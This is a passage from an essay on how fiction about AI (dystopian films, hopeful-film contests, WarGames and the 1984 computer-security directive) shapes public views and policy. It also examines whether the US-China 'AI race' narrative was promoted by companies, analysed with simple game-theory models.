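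Some critics worry less about whether the dangers in films are real than about the problems they distract from. The Royal Society feared that implausible robots would overshadow biased decisions, threats to privacy and weak digital infrastructure, which are all harder to turn into a good story. In a 2026 Qubit article about their research, *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, Vicsek and Pinter add the surveillance of workers, deepfakes, AI's energy use and the concentration of power in a few companies. They report that AI ethics specialists spent years arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms.

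Vicsek and Pinter agree that present harms need attention but think future dangers deserve some too. For them, the practical question is how to divide attention, research money and regulators' time between the two. They also point out that both sides have interests. An AI company that warns of catastrophe advertises the power of its product, while a company that plays down the danger may be hoping to avoid regulation.

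The British survey is some evidence against the claim that fiction distracts the public. Respondents were at least as worried about losing jobs and human company as about computers becoming more powerful than people. But the survey had no questions about biased decisions or privacy, so films may still have drawn attention away from those issues.

### From false beliefs to a narrow imagination

Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest suggest a different complaint. They interviewed half the students between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025, excluding students of science and engineering and anyone working in IT. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction.

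The interviewers first asked each student to imagine a good and a bad future with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, without considering how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

Students readily described bad futures, including robot uprisings, machine dictatorships and a world with no use for people. About a third of them used a film as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

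The students described the good future briefly and vaguely. They hoped for better healthcare and safer work, or for machines to wash the dishes, and one extended the idea of a robot vacuum cleaner to the whole house. Few imagined a society organised differently from today's. More than half said the bad future was easier to describe. Some who found the good future easier may have been expressing a wish, since one said his reason was that he wanted it to happen.

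Only two students thought science fiction highly realistic. Six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most thought it contained a little truth, greatly exaggerated. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away and thought modest improvements in daily life were much more achievable. A few had become more positive about AI in reaction to the films' gloom.

By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought using AI had shown them that the films exaggerated, while others thought its rapid progress made the films more believable. The good futures students imagined still looked much like the present with more gadgets.

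Vicsek and Pinter call this difference between detailed dystopias and thin utopias an "imagination gap". If they are right, correcting false beliefs would not help much, because most of the students didn't hold them. People who can picture only the companies' plans or a catastrophe may think they have to accept one or prevent the other, and never ask who should own AI or what it should be for. Yudkowsky similarly thought the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginations was that it stops people from using their own.

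Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that sixty educated young people in one city can't represent Hungary, let alone anywhere else. The interviews also don't show that films caused the gap. Disasters may be easier to describe than happy societies, which would give films and students the same bias without one causing the other. The researchers did not ask about AI races, and none of the main themes they report from the bad futures involves one. This at least fits the idea that uprising stories leave little room for race stories.

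### Paying for hopeful stories

The Future of Life Institute has tried to fill this gap. Its page *Worldbuilding competition* describes media depictions of the future as "overwhelmingly dystopian", a stronger claim than Maynard's film count supports. In 2022 the institute offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible and attractive futures with artificial general intelligence. Entrants submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about daily life, answers to a list of questions, and a piece of art, music or video. The institute also helped set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning script is about a murder in a town where AI serves everyone equally.

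The Future of Life Institute asked entrants in its 2022 contest how their worlds had avoided AI arms races and wars. That is close to the plot in which rivals agree to slow down and succeed, which the race stories in the previous section lacked. But under the contest's ground rules, the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, no major war had broken out and the future looked bright, so entrants could decide only how the world had avoided disaster.

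The institute said that the contest was not about prediction and that its rules were meant to focus entrants on how to avoid wars and catastrophes. Some readers of its announcement were still uneasy. One compared it to asking people in January 2020 for cheerful stories about Covid. Writers would have imagined a milder virus, better masks and more obedient citizens, and a government that planned around their stories would have chosen bad policies. Similarly, someone writing a happy story about AI may assume, without saying so, that the technology advances slowly or is easy to control. The reader suggested that entrants keep such facts realistic and have people reach a good outcome through actions that might be very difficult.

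A newer and much richer contest aims more openly to persuade. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, launched the Future Vision XPRIZE in March 2026 with about $3.5 million for optimistic films about technology. According to Observer's *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative* (2026), he wants to steer public attitudes to AI away from fear, and his backers include Google, the head of Salesforce and the investor Ben Horowitz. One of the four judges was a Google vice-president (XPRIZE, 2026). *Technologie und Zukunft*, a commentary in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, argues that such companies' grand promises tend to fade once billions are at stake. Vicsek and Pinter want more hopeful stories but also warn against using them to whitewash technology firms.

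*The Gifted* won the Future Vision XPRIZE from more than 2,500 entries and will get $2.5 million towards a full-length version. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) describes a story in which an 11-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice in code, and something emerges across the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone. The film still has a lone inventor and an AI that unexpectedly spreads through computer networks, though this AI is benevolent. A viewer who learned about AI from *The Gifted* would have much the same mistaken idea of how AI develops as a viewer of *The Terminator*, but less reason to be careful.

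Hopeful films would make expectations more accurate only if people were already too pessimistic. Most of the Budapest students doubted the dystopias and expected modest improvements, and the British respondents thought an easier life was the most likely of the eight outcomes. The public also gets ideas about AI from sources other than films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of *New York Times* articles in which coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. For people like these students, hopeful films could add to a bias instead of correcting one.

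The Future of Life Institute itself worries that vivid pictures of disaster make people respond to the possibility of a bad outcome and ignore its probability. A vivid picture of success could have the same effect. Hopeful stories have a better chance of widening what people can imagine, which is what Vicsek and Pinter want from them. A story about a difficult treaty between rivals would do this better than another story about a kind machine.

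## The case that fiction warns and prepares

In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the Air Force, warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network and move through it freely. The Pentagon was about to open ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar, the warning annoyed the project's chief scientist, who thought that adding security at that stage would be like telling the Wright brothers to carry twenty passengers on their first flight. The network opened without it. Sixteen years later, Ronald Reagan saw the same danger in a film and asked his most senior general about it.

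People who value fiction as a warning usually have a case like this in mind, and they don't have to claim that films predict anything. Yudkowsky is right that an invented event isn't evidence, but a leader who asks whether a film's plot is possible is using the film only as a reason to look for evidence. Experts may have known the answer for years and put it in papers that no president reads, and a story can make the same point in a form that a president remembers.

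Stories may also let leaders practise making difficult decisions. In *The Final Reckoning*, the American president has to decide whether to strike other nuclear powers before an AI takes over their missiles. No real president has faced a similar choice, and one who has argued about it after a film might decide better than one who first considers it during a crisis. This should be truer of race stories than of most fiction, since a race would leave little time to think. But this benefit is much harder to test than the claim that a film once made a president ask a question.

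### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

The screenwriters of *WarGames*, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, weren't sure that a teenager could reach a military computer by telephone, so they asked Ware. Ware had helped design software for the real computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He told them that it had no official outside connection, but that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a way in. His old warning therefore appeared in the film almost unchanged.

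*WarGames* reached Reagan through luck and good connections. Lasker's parents had often had the Reagans to dinner, and in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* he recalls phoning Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening. The Reagan Library's list of films the president watched shows that he saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, remembers that Mrs Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, but he was referring to the scene in which the hero uses the ring from a soda can to make a free call from a payphone.

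Most retellings of what happened next follow *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with participants and on Reagan Library documents. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met senior officials and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and described the plot in detail while some of his listeners tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first presidential directive on computer security, on 17 September 1984.

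The meeting certainly took place. The Reagan Library's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) list Vessey as a participant and include a memo naming 16 members of Congress who came. But these papers can't show what Reagan said once he put his cards down. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), published 25 years before Kaplan's article, also describes him retelling the plot. "He had tied into NORAD!" Reagan said of the hero. In that version, though, the meeting came two days after the screening, the audience was a group of Democratic congressmen, and Reagan asked Vessey nothing. One account may have the details wrong, or Reagan may have told the story twice.

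Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for the weekend of the screening mentions the weather, his horse and a way to cook a steak, but not the film. His entry for 8 June mentions "good meetings" but no question to Vessey. He did sometimes write about films. That October he wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, "left me greatly depressed". The lack of a similar line about *WarGames* is weak evidence against the idea that it shook him. The account of his famous question depends on memories that Kaplan collected. He probably did ask it, since Kaplan is specific about who answered and how, but the exact wording may not be reliable.

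The link between the answer and the directive is partly documented and partly inferred. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham could answer quickly because he knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he assumed that other countries could learn to do the same to America. The best evidence for the link is that he then became the main author of the directive, NSDD-145.

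A CIA official's note of 7 September 1983, filed with an early draft called *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), complicates the story. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The official pointed out that adding computers changed the policy's scope significantly, and that the NSA's role was controversial. The addition of computers is what we would expect if Reagan's question had started the work, but also if the NSA wanted more authority, and the official mentioned neither the question nor the film.

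The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) gives the rapid spread of microelectronics as the reason for acting. It lists foreign nations first among the threats, followed by terrorists and criminals. The public text doesn't mention teenagers or any film, though censors cut at least one paragraph. This omission proves little, because a president would be unlikely to cite *WarGames* in a national security directive.

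Congress had also taken an interest in computer crime before *WarGames* came out. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a September 1982 hearing on a computer crime bill. *Attacks on computers*, a paper from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers six House bills on computer crime and several days of hearings about real computer enthusiasts, including a Milwaukee group called the 414s. In GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Congress's auditors found the directive broadly in line with what a House subcommittee's report had recommended. So legislators were reaching similar conclusions by another route, though not entirely independently of the film. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it at key hearings.

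The film probably hastened the directive, and it drew a president's attention to a subject that already concerned Ware and Latham. The popular version of the story, such as the one in an Associated Press guide to AI films on WTOP's website, leaves out everything between Vessey's answer and the new safeguards.

The preparation didn't last long either. NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing computers across the country, including private ones. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who cared about civil liberties, got a law passed that overrode it. The committee Reagan set up did exist, though some retellings claim it didn't. *SIG(I) on CI and Security Matters* (1985), the papers for a December 1985 meeting, lists the committee's minutes, and the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) shows officials still making policy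 under the directive a year later. But by Kaplan's account, the issue soon vanished from high-level politics. When real intruders brought it back in the Clinton years, senior officials who had never heard of NSDD-145, or had forgotten it, were shocked.

The main argument of *WarGames* is that nobody should let a computer decide when to fire nuclear missiles, but Reagan asked about the hacker. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters, believes that both superpowers put more people in control of their weapons after the film, but he gives no evidence. An aide who watched the film with Reagan wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it reinforced Reagan's opposition to nuclear arms and did not change his thinking. The best documented case of an AI film influencing a government is therefore about computer security and has little to do with AI.

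The Reagan Library lists more than 350 film screenings during Reagan's presidency, including *Return of the Jedi* two days before *WarGames*. Any argument based on the directive that followed *WarGames* should also account for the hundreds of screenings that led to nothing similar.

A story about an AI race would also be harder to use as a warning than *WarGames*, which has no AI race in it. Latham already knew the answer to Reagan's question. If a president watched a race story and asked whether a rival country was about to build a superintelligence, the intelligence agencies might not know, and advisers who wanted a bigger AI budget would have good reason to reply that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

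### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Joe Biden watched *Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend in 2023, and on 30 October that year he signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), quotes Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him. If Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed was describing a man who was already worried, and he didn't connect the film with any part of the order, so headlines saying that the film inspired the order go well beyond his account.

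Biden had many other reasons to worry about AI. His Cabinet had discussed it at two meetings, and his science advisers had focused on it at two others. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of someone's voice into an invented conversation. In June 2023, before the film reached cinemas in July, he told campaigners at a meeting on AI in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. The White House also secured voluntary safety commitments from the leading AI companies that year.

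The order's contents fit those meetings better than they fit the film. Boak and O'Brien trace its provisions on labelling AI-generated material to Biden's alarm at false images and voices. The film's villain also fakes images and voices, so the film may have added to that alarm. But the order also required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, and a film about spies chasing a key seems unlikely to have inspired that requirement.

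Reagan brought up a subject that was not on the agenda of his meeting. Biden's staff had already been working on AI for months, so a film had much less to add. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A story's effect on one president does not carry over to the next, who has different advisers and may have watched or read something else. Vice-President JD Vance, for example, read *AI 2027*.

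### Stories written for planners

Some experts try to repeat the success of *WarGames*. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this "The WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that many scientific advisers hope to frighten the public into supporting their cause. The virus expert Ian Lipkin worked on *Contagion* to alert people to the danger of pandemics. Advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted people to take asteroids seriously, and Kirby thinks the films helped bring about public hearings. But attention doesn't always lead to preparation. *Contagion* came out in 2011, and most governments were still badly unprepared for Covid nine years later.

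Armed forces have gone further and ordered stories for their own planners. P. W. Singer, an American defence analyst, and August Cole, a former journalist, wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), in which China and Russia attack the United States and tampered microchips cripple American weapons. The novel has hundreds of endnotes, because Singer and Cole try to use only technology that exists or is in development. They call the method "useful fiction", and have since written stories for military clients and taught officers to write their own. Their second novel, *Burn-In* (2020), gives an FBI agent a robot partner in a country that automation has thrown into turmoil. Neither book is about an AI race, though the rivals in *Ghost Fleet* are the countries people usually mean when they talk about one.

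France announced a similar project in 2019. The armed forces ministry recruited science-fiction writers and illustrators as a "Red Team" to imagine threats the country might face between 2030 and 2060, with officers and scientists to advise them. The ministry published some of the scenarios, including one about a nation of pirates, and kept others secret.

Stories of this kind have an advantage over Hollywood films because the writer starts from a problem that planners really have and doesn't have to add a romance or leave room for a sequel. But the endnotes, which show that a weapon is real, may also lead a reader to think they show how the war would go. Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence applies here too, and the endnotes make the mistake look more respectable.

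Evidence that the method works is thin. Supporters mostly point to senior officers who have read the stories and praised them, but an officer can enjoy a story and plan no better afterwards. A staff college could test the method by giving half its students a story and the other half a plain briefing with the same facts, then putting everyone through the same crisis exercise. Neither Singer and Cole's work nor the French project is known to have been tested this way, and the stories might not do better, since stories don't reliably persuade people more than plain information does. The French project is even harder to judge because it is secret, so outsiders would probably never hear about a scenario that had changed a weapons programme.

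### The campaign against killer robots

If fiction can warn people into action, it should have done so among campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Their coalition even calls itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Carpenter interviewed leading advocates at length and observed key campaign events to explore how science fiction bears on their work. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, seems to have come to the cause through her career rather than a film. She had worked on the campaign to ban landmines, and autonomous weapons were a natural next step.

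The campaigners did use fiction when it helped them repeat messages they already had. In February 2014, as a new version of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, Wareham wrote a piece for the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

Fiction may do more to give people on opposite sides something to talk about than to warn them of a danger. A campaigner and a military lawyer may disagree about every clause of a treaty, but both probably know what the Terminator is. That would be a benefit, though a smaller one than a warning.

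Campaigners' own accounts may not show whether fiction influenced them, since people can deny its influence even after bringing up films themselves, as some of the Budapest students did. Professional campaigners have an extra reason to deny it, because an advocate who admits to getting the idea from a film is easy to mock. Carpenter also watched campaigners at work, which is a useful check on what they say, but it can't rule out the influence of a film someone saw as a child.

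Governments in an AI race would need common ground even more than the campaigners did, because American and Chinese officials would have to discuss what each side fears the other is building. *The Terminator* might help them start talking, but it would be less useful after that because it has no rival laboratory. A story about an AI race could replace it only if both delegations had seen it.

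## The case that race stories help to cause the race

The builders in a race story would take the same risks even if they were wrong about how close their rival was. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that this could happen outside fiction. Officials and executives had begun to talk about AI as a race, and the two Cambridge researchers thought the dangers of such talk, like those of an actual race, included cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict.

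Suppose American officials believe that China will soon have an AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage. They relax the rules for their own companies, stop selling China the best chips and discourage joint research on safety. Chinese officials had more modest plans, but now they see a country trying to dominate them, so they speed up. The Americans then have good evidence for a belief that was false when they formed it. A self-fulfilling expectation like this is harder to correct than an ordinary mistake because the rival's behaviour eventually confirms it.

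Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the belief is false. In his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he describes the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent, and that the government mainly wants businesses to adopt AI. They argue that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China to justify it.

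Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, but think it may feel compelled to start if enough Americans insist that it already has. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might even act pre-emptively if it takes talk of Western domination seriously.

### What "fiction" means here

Ó hÉigeartaigh uses "fiction" to mean a false political claim, so he isn't blaming novelists. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) uses the word the same way when it describes the race as a "convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". Calling this claim the "race narrative" and keeping "race story" for novels and films avoids confusing the two.

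There is little evidence that race stories produced the race narrative. The narrative's known sources are mostly government plans, history and philosophy. Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in the philosophy book *Superintelligence* (2014). Politicians who want a national AI project compare it to the Manhattan Project.

Some writers bring fiction into discussions of the race. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) cites *The Terminator* and defends science fiction as prophetic, arguing that it predicted the submarine and the atomic bomb. But someone already worried about China could have chosen the film afterwards as an illustration. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, claims more broadly that speculation about AI drives the industry's practices and stirs political debate. That may well be true, but most of this speculation comes from company founders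 and philosophers. The written scenario *AI 2027* is harder to classify, and Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls it science fiction.

The plots don't fit very well either. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that a country might race against an opponent who isn't racing. In all seven race stories compared earlier, the rival is real, though in *Colossus* it is secret at first. Someone who knew only these stories might be too ready to believe in a hidden rival, but nobody seems to have tested this.

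Fiction may even slow a race. Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An official who dismisses it will neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but will also see less reason to attack a rival's laboratories.

### Lobbying with the race narrative

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the most detailed account of how the race narrative spread. It draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so it is not an independent check on his argument, though much of the article concerns public statements and contracts.

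The investigation's account begins in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate after a scandal over users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors.

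Other companies used the same argument to win military work. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told the president in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that America "Must Win the AI War".

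Companies have also invoked China to fight regulation. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. China comes up in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safeguards at home and settle for vague principles abroad. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

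Companies also cite the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If both can appeal to the same race, the narrative may do less to shape their aims than to make them sound patriotic.

A lobbyist's use of an argument also doesn't show that it worked. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark suggests the companies were exploiting a fear that many politicians already had. None of the advertisements, testimony and submissions that Transformer quotes mentions a novel or a film.

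The strongest example of the narrative's influence on policy is the Biden administration's restriction of chip exports to China in October 2022. Transformer and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* link the controls partly to a belief that whoever reached AGI first would win lasting dominance. Several of the people involved came from research institutes and had worried about AI for years, so Silicon Valley's promotion of the idea does not fully explain the policy. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded some of the research institutes and congressional fellowships involved.

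### Two games

A simple game shows how a claim about a rival could change what a country does. Two rivals each choose whether to build AI carefully or fast, without knowing the other's choice. Each outcome is scored in invented points, and more points are better.

| What happens | Points in the first game | Points in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 each | 3 each |
| Both are fast | 2 each | 1 each |
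| You are fast and the rival is careful | 3 for you | 4 for you |
| You are careful and the rival is fast | 0 for you | 0 for you |

In the first game, let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. Care earns 4 points against a careful rival and nothing against a fast one, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Speed earns 3 points against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is therefore better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above 2/3.

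Suppose an American official puts the chance that China will be careful at 0.75. Care is then worth 3 points and speed 2.75, so the official chooses care. A speech about China's race to superintelligence lowers the estimate to 0.6. Care is now worth 2.4 points and speed 2.6, so the official chooses speed, although nothing has changed in China. If a Chinese official hears the speech and becomes equally suspicious of America, both countries go fast and get 2 points each instead of 4, and each can cite the other's speed as proof that the speech was right.

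The speech changes the decision only because the official started near the threshold. It would make no difference to someone whose estimate fell from 0.95 to 0.8, or to someone who started at 0.5 and was already going fast.

In the second game, care is worth 3*p* and speed is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Speed is always one point better, so the race narrative doesn't change the official's choice. The official chooses speed both before and after the speech, and would choose it even if China were certain to be careful.

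Game theorists call the first game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they don't trust each other. The second is a prisoner's dilemma.

But the race narrative can also change how much the official values winning. If the speech convinces the official that beating a careful rival would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the 3 in the first game might become a 5. Speed would then be better whatever China did, making the first game a prisoner's dilemma. So anyone who calls the narrative harmless because the race is already a prisoner's dilemma still has to explain why the players value winning so highly.

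### Which game is closer to reality?

The answer depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to end in catastrophe. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, works this out for a race in which each side can build superintelligence or hold off. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds it safely, that side gains *W* and the other loses the same amount. If the superintelligence causes a catastrophe, both lose *D*.

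Let *q* be the chance that it goes wrong. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which falls below zero, the value of nobody building, once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The race is a stag hunt above that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. According to the post, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both put the risk at 10% or more.

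One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might value winning far more than this. The threshold would then rise, and the same 10% risk might no longer justify taking care.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats the race as mainly a problem of trust, because the same power that makes superintelligence worth racing for makes the race extremely dangerous. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, instead assumes that exactly one of two countries will build AGI and that each chooses only whether to speed up at the expense of safety. In this model, countries tend to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on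 the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds catastrophic risks that build up over time and finds that they could make cooperation possible.

These models disagree less than their titles suggest, since in all of them the danger of AI can give rivals a reason to cooperate. If uprising films such as *The Terminator* make leaders more afraid of losing control, the films give those leaders more reason to be careful and may do more to restrain a race than race stories do to encourage one. This is a guess, since none of the models includes films.

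Observers can't tell which game two rivals are in just by watching them race, because rivals can race in both games. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. They could have ended up there because they mistrusted each other or because speed really was the better choice. The AI researcher Katja Grace argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't show that going fast is the best selfish move. She thinks people who assume it is give up on coordination too early.

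*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) offers a little evidence about what people expect of the rival. It reports on role-playing exercises in which people act as governments and AI companies. Players portrayed China as at least as serious about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either. The players were acting parts, so this is a poor guide to real officials, but it doesn't fit the idea that everyone who thinks about a race assumes China will be reckless.

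### The reply that the rivalry is real

The simplest objection to this argument is that the United States and China are competing, and would be whatever anyone said about it. In May 2025, according to UTS (2025), the Senate held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", the US government extended a ban on Huawei's AI chips worldwide, and Trump signed large chip deals in the Middle East. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Sergey Brin urged Google's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI.

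Chinese companies are close enough to cause worry. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model on the day Trump took office in 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. In *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, McBride says he thinks complacency is the greater danger and that China could pull ahead by using AI throughout its economy.

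On this view, lobbyists and novelists are describing competition that anyone can see, and companies would compete for customers, staff and chips even if nobody had ever used the phrase "AI race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted much of this in 2018, when they wrote that race talk reflected real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambitions. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call some rivalry inevitable for now.

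The reply is a strong argument about the companies, but it doesn't show that governments are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A secret programme wouldn't appear in published plans, but Transformer also found no sign that Beijing was gathering the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need.

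American policy is inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that whoever came first would dominate the world would be unlikely to do that. Either American leaders don't fully believe the race narrative, or they believe it but put other interests first. Either way, the narrative affects policy less than its critics fear, even if it is useful for defeating regulations.

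China specialists also disagree about whether the AI race has a finishing line. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the writer Dan Wang doubts that a lead would be decisive. If America built a superintelligence, he argues, Chinese laboratories would soon build one too, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. The Institute's Sam Roggeveen replies that the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first. He is surely right, but the Americans still overestimated their rival. They started building the bomb largely because they feared a German one, and Germany turned out to be far from building one.

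Some of the evidence for real rivalry may itself result from the narrative. For example, a belief about AGI helped to produce the chip controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions push China to look for leverage elsewhere, including over Taiwan. Those moves would look much the same whether or not the original fear was accurate.

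To show that the race narrative made China race, Ó hÉigeartaigh would need evidence that Chinese officials changed course because of what Americans said. The closest thing in Transformer's investigation comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the opening of America's AI Action Plan, which announces a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This fits the theory, but it is one person's remark, and Chinese leaders may have had other reasons to resist such rules.

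### The proposals to slow down

On 30 November 2026, leaders of two companies that had used the race narrative called for a slower approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Passing each limit would require proof of adequate safeguards.

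Anthropic's delay is some evidence that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a player always loses a point by being careful, so nobody should do it alone, yet Anthropic delayed without waiting for its rivals to agree. If companies can choose to slow down while the competition is this close, the claim that they have no choice looks more like an excuse.

OpenAI's proposal is weaker evidence because it would make sense in either game. In both, the players would rather all be careful than all be fast, so they would welcome an agreement that binds their rivals. The proposal also suggests that OpenAI's leaders feel real pressure from competitors.

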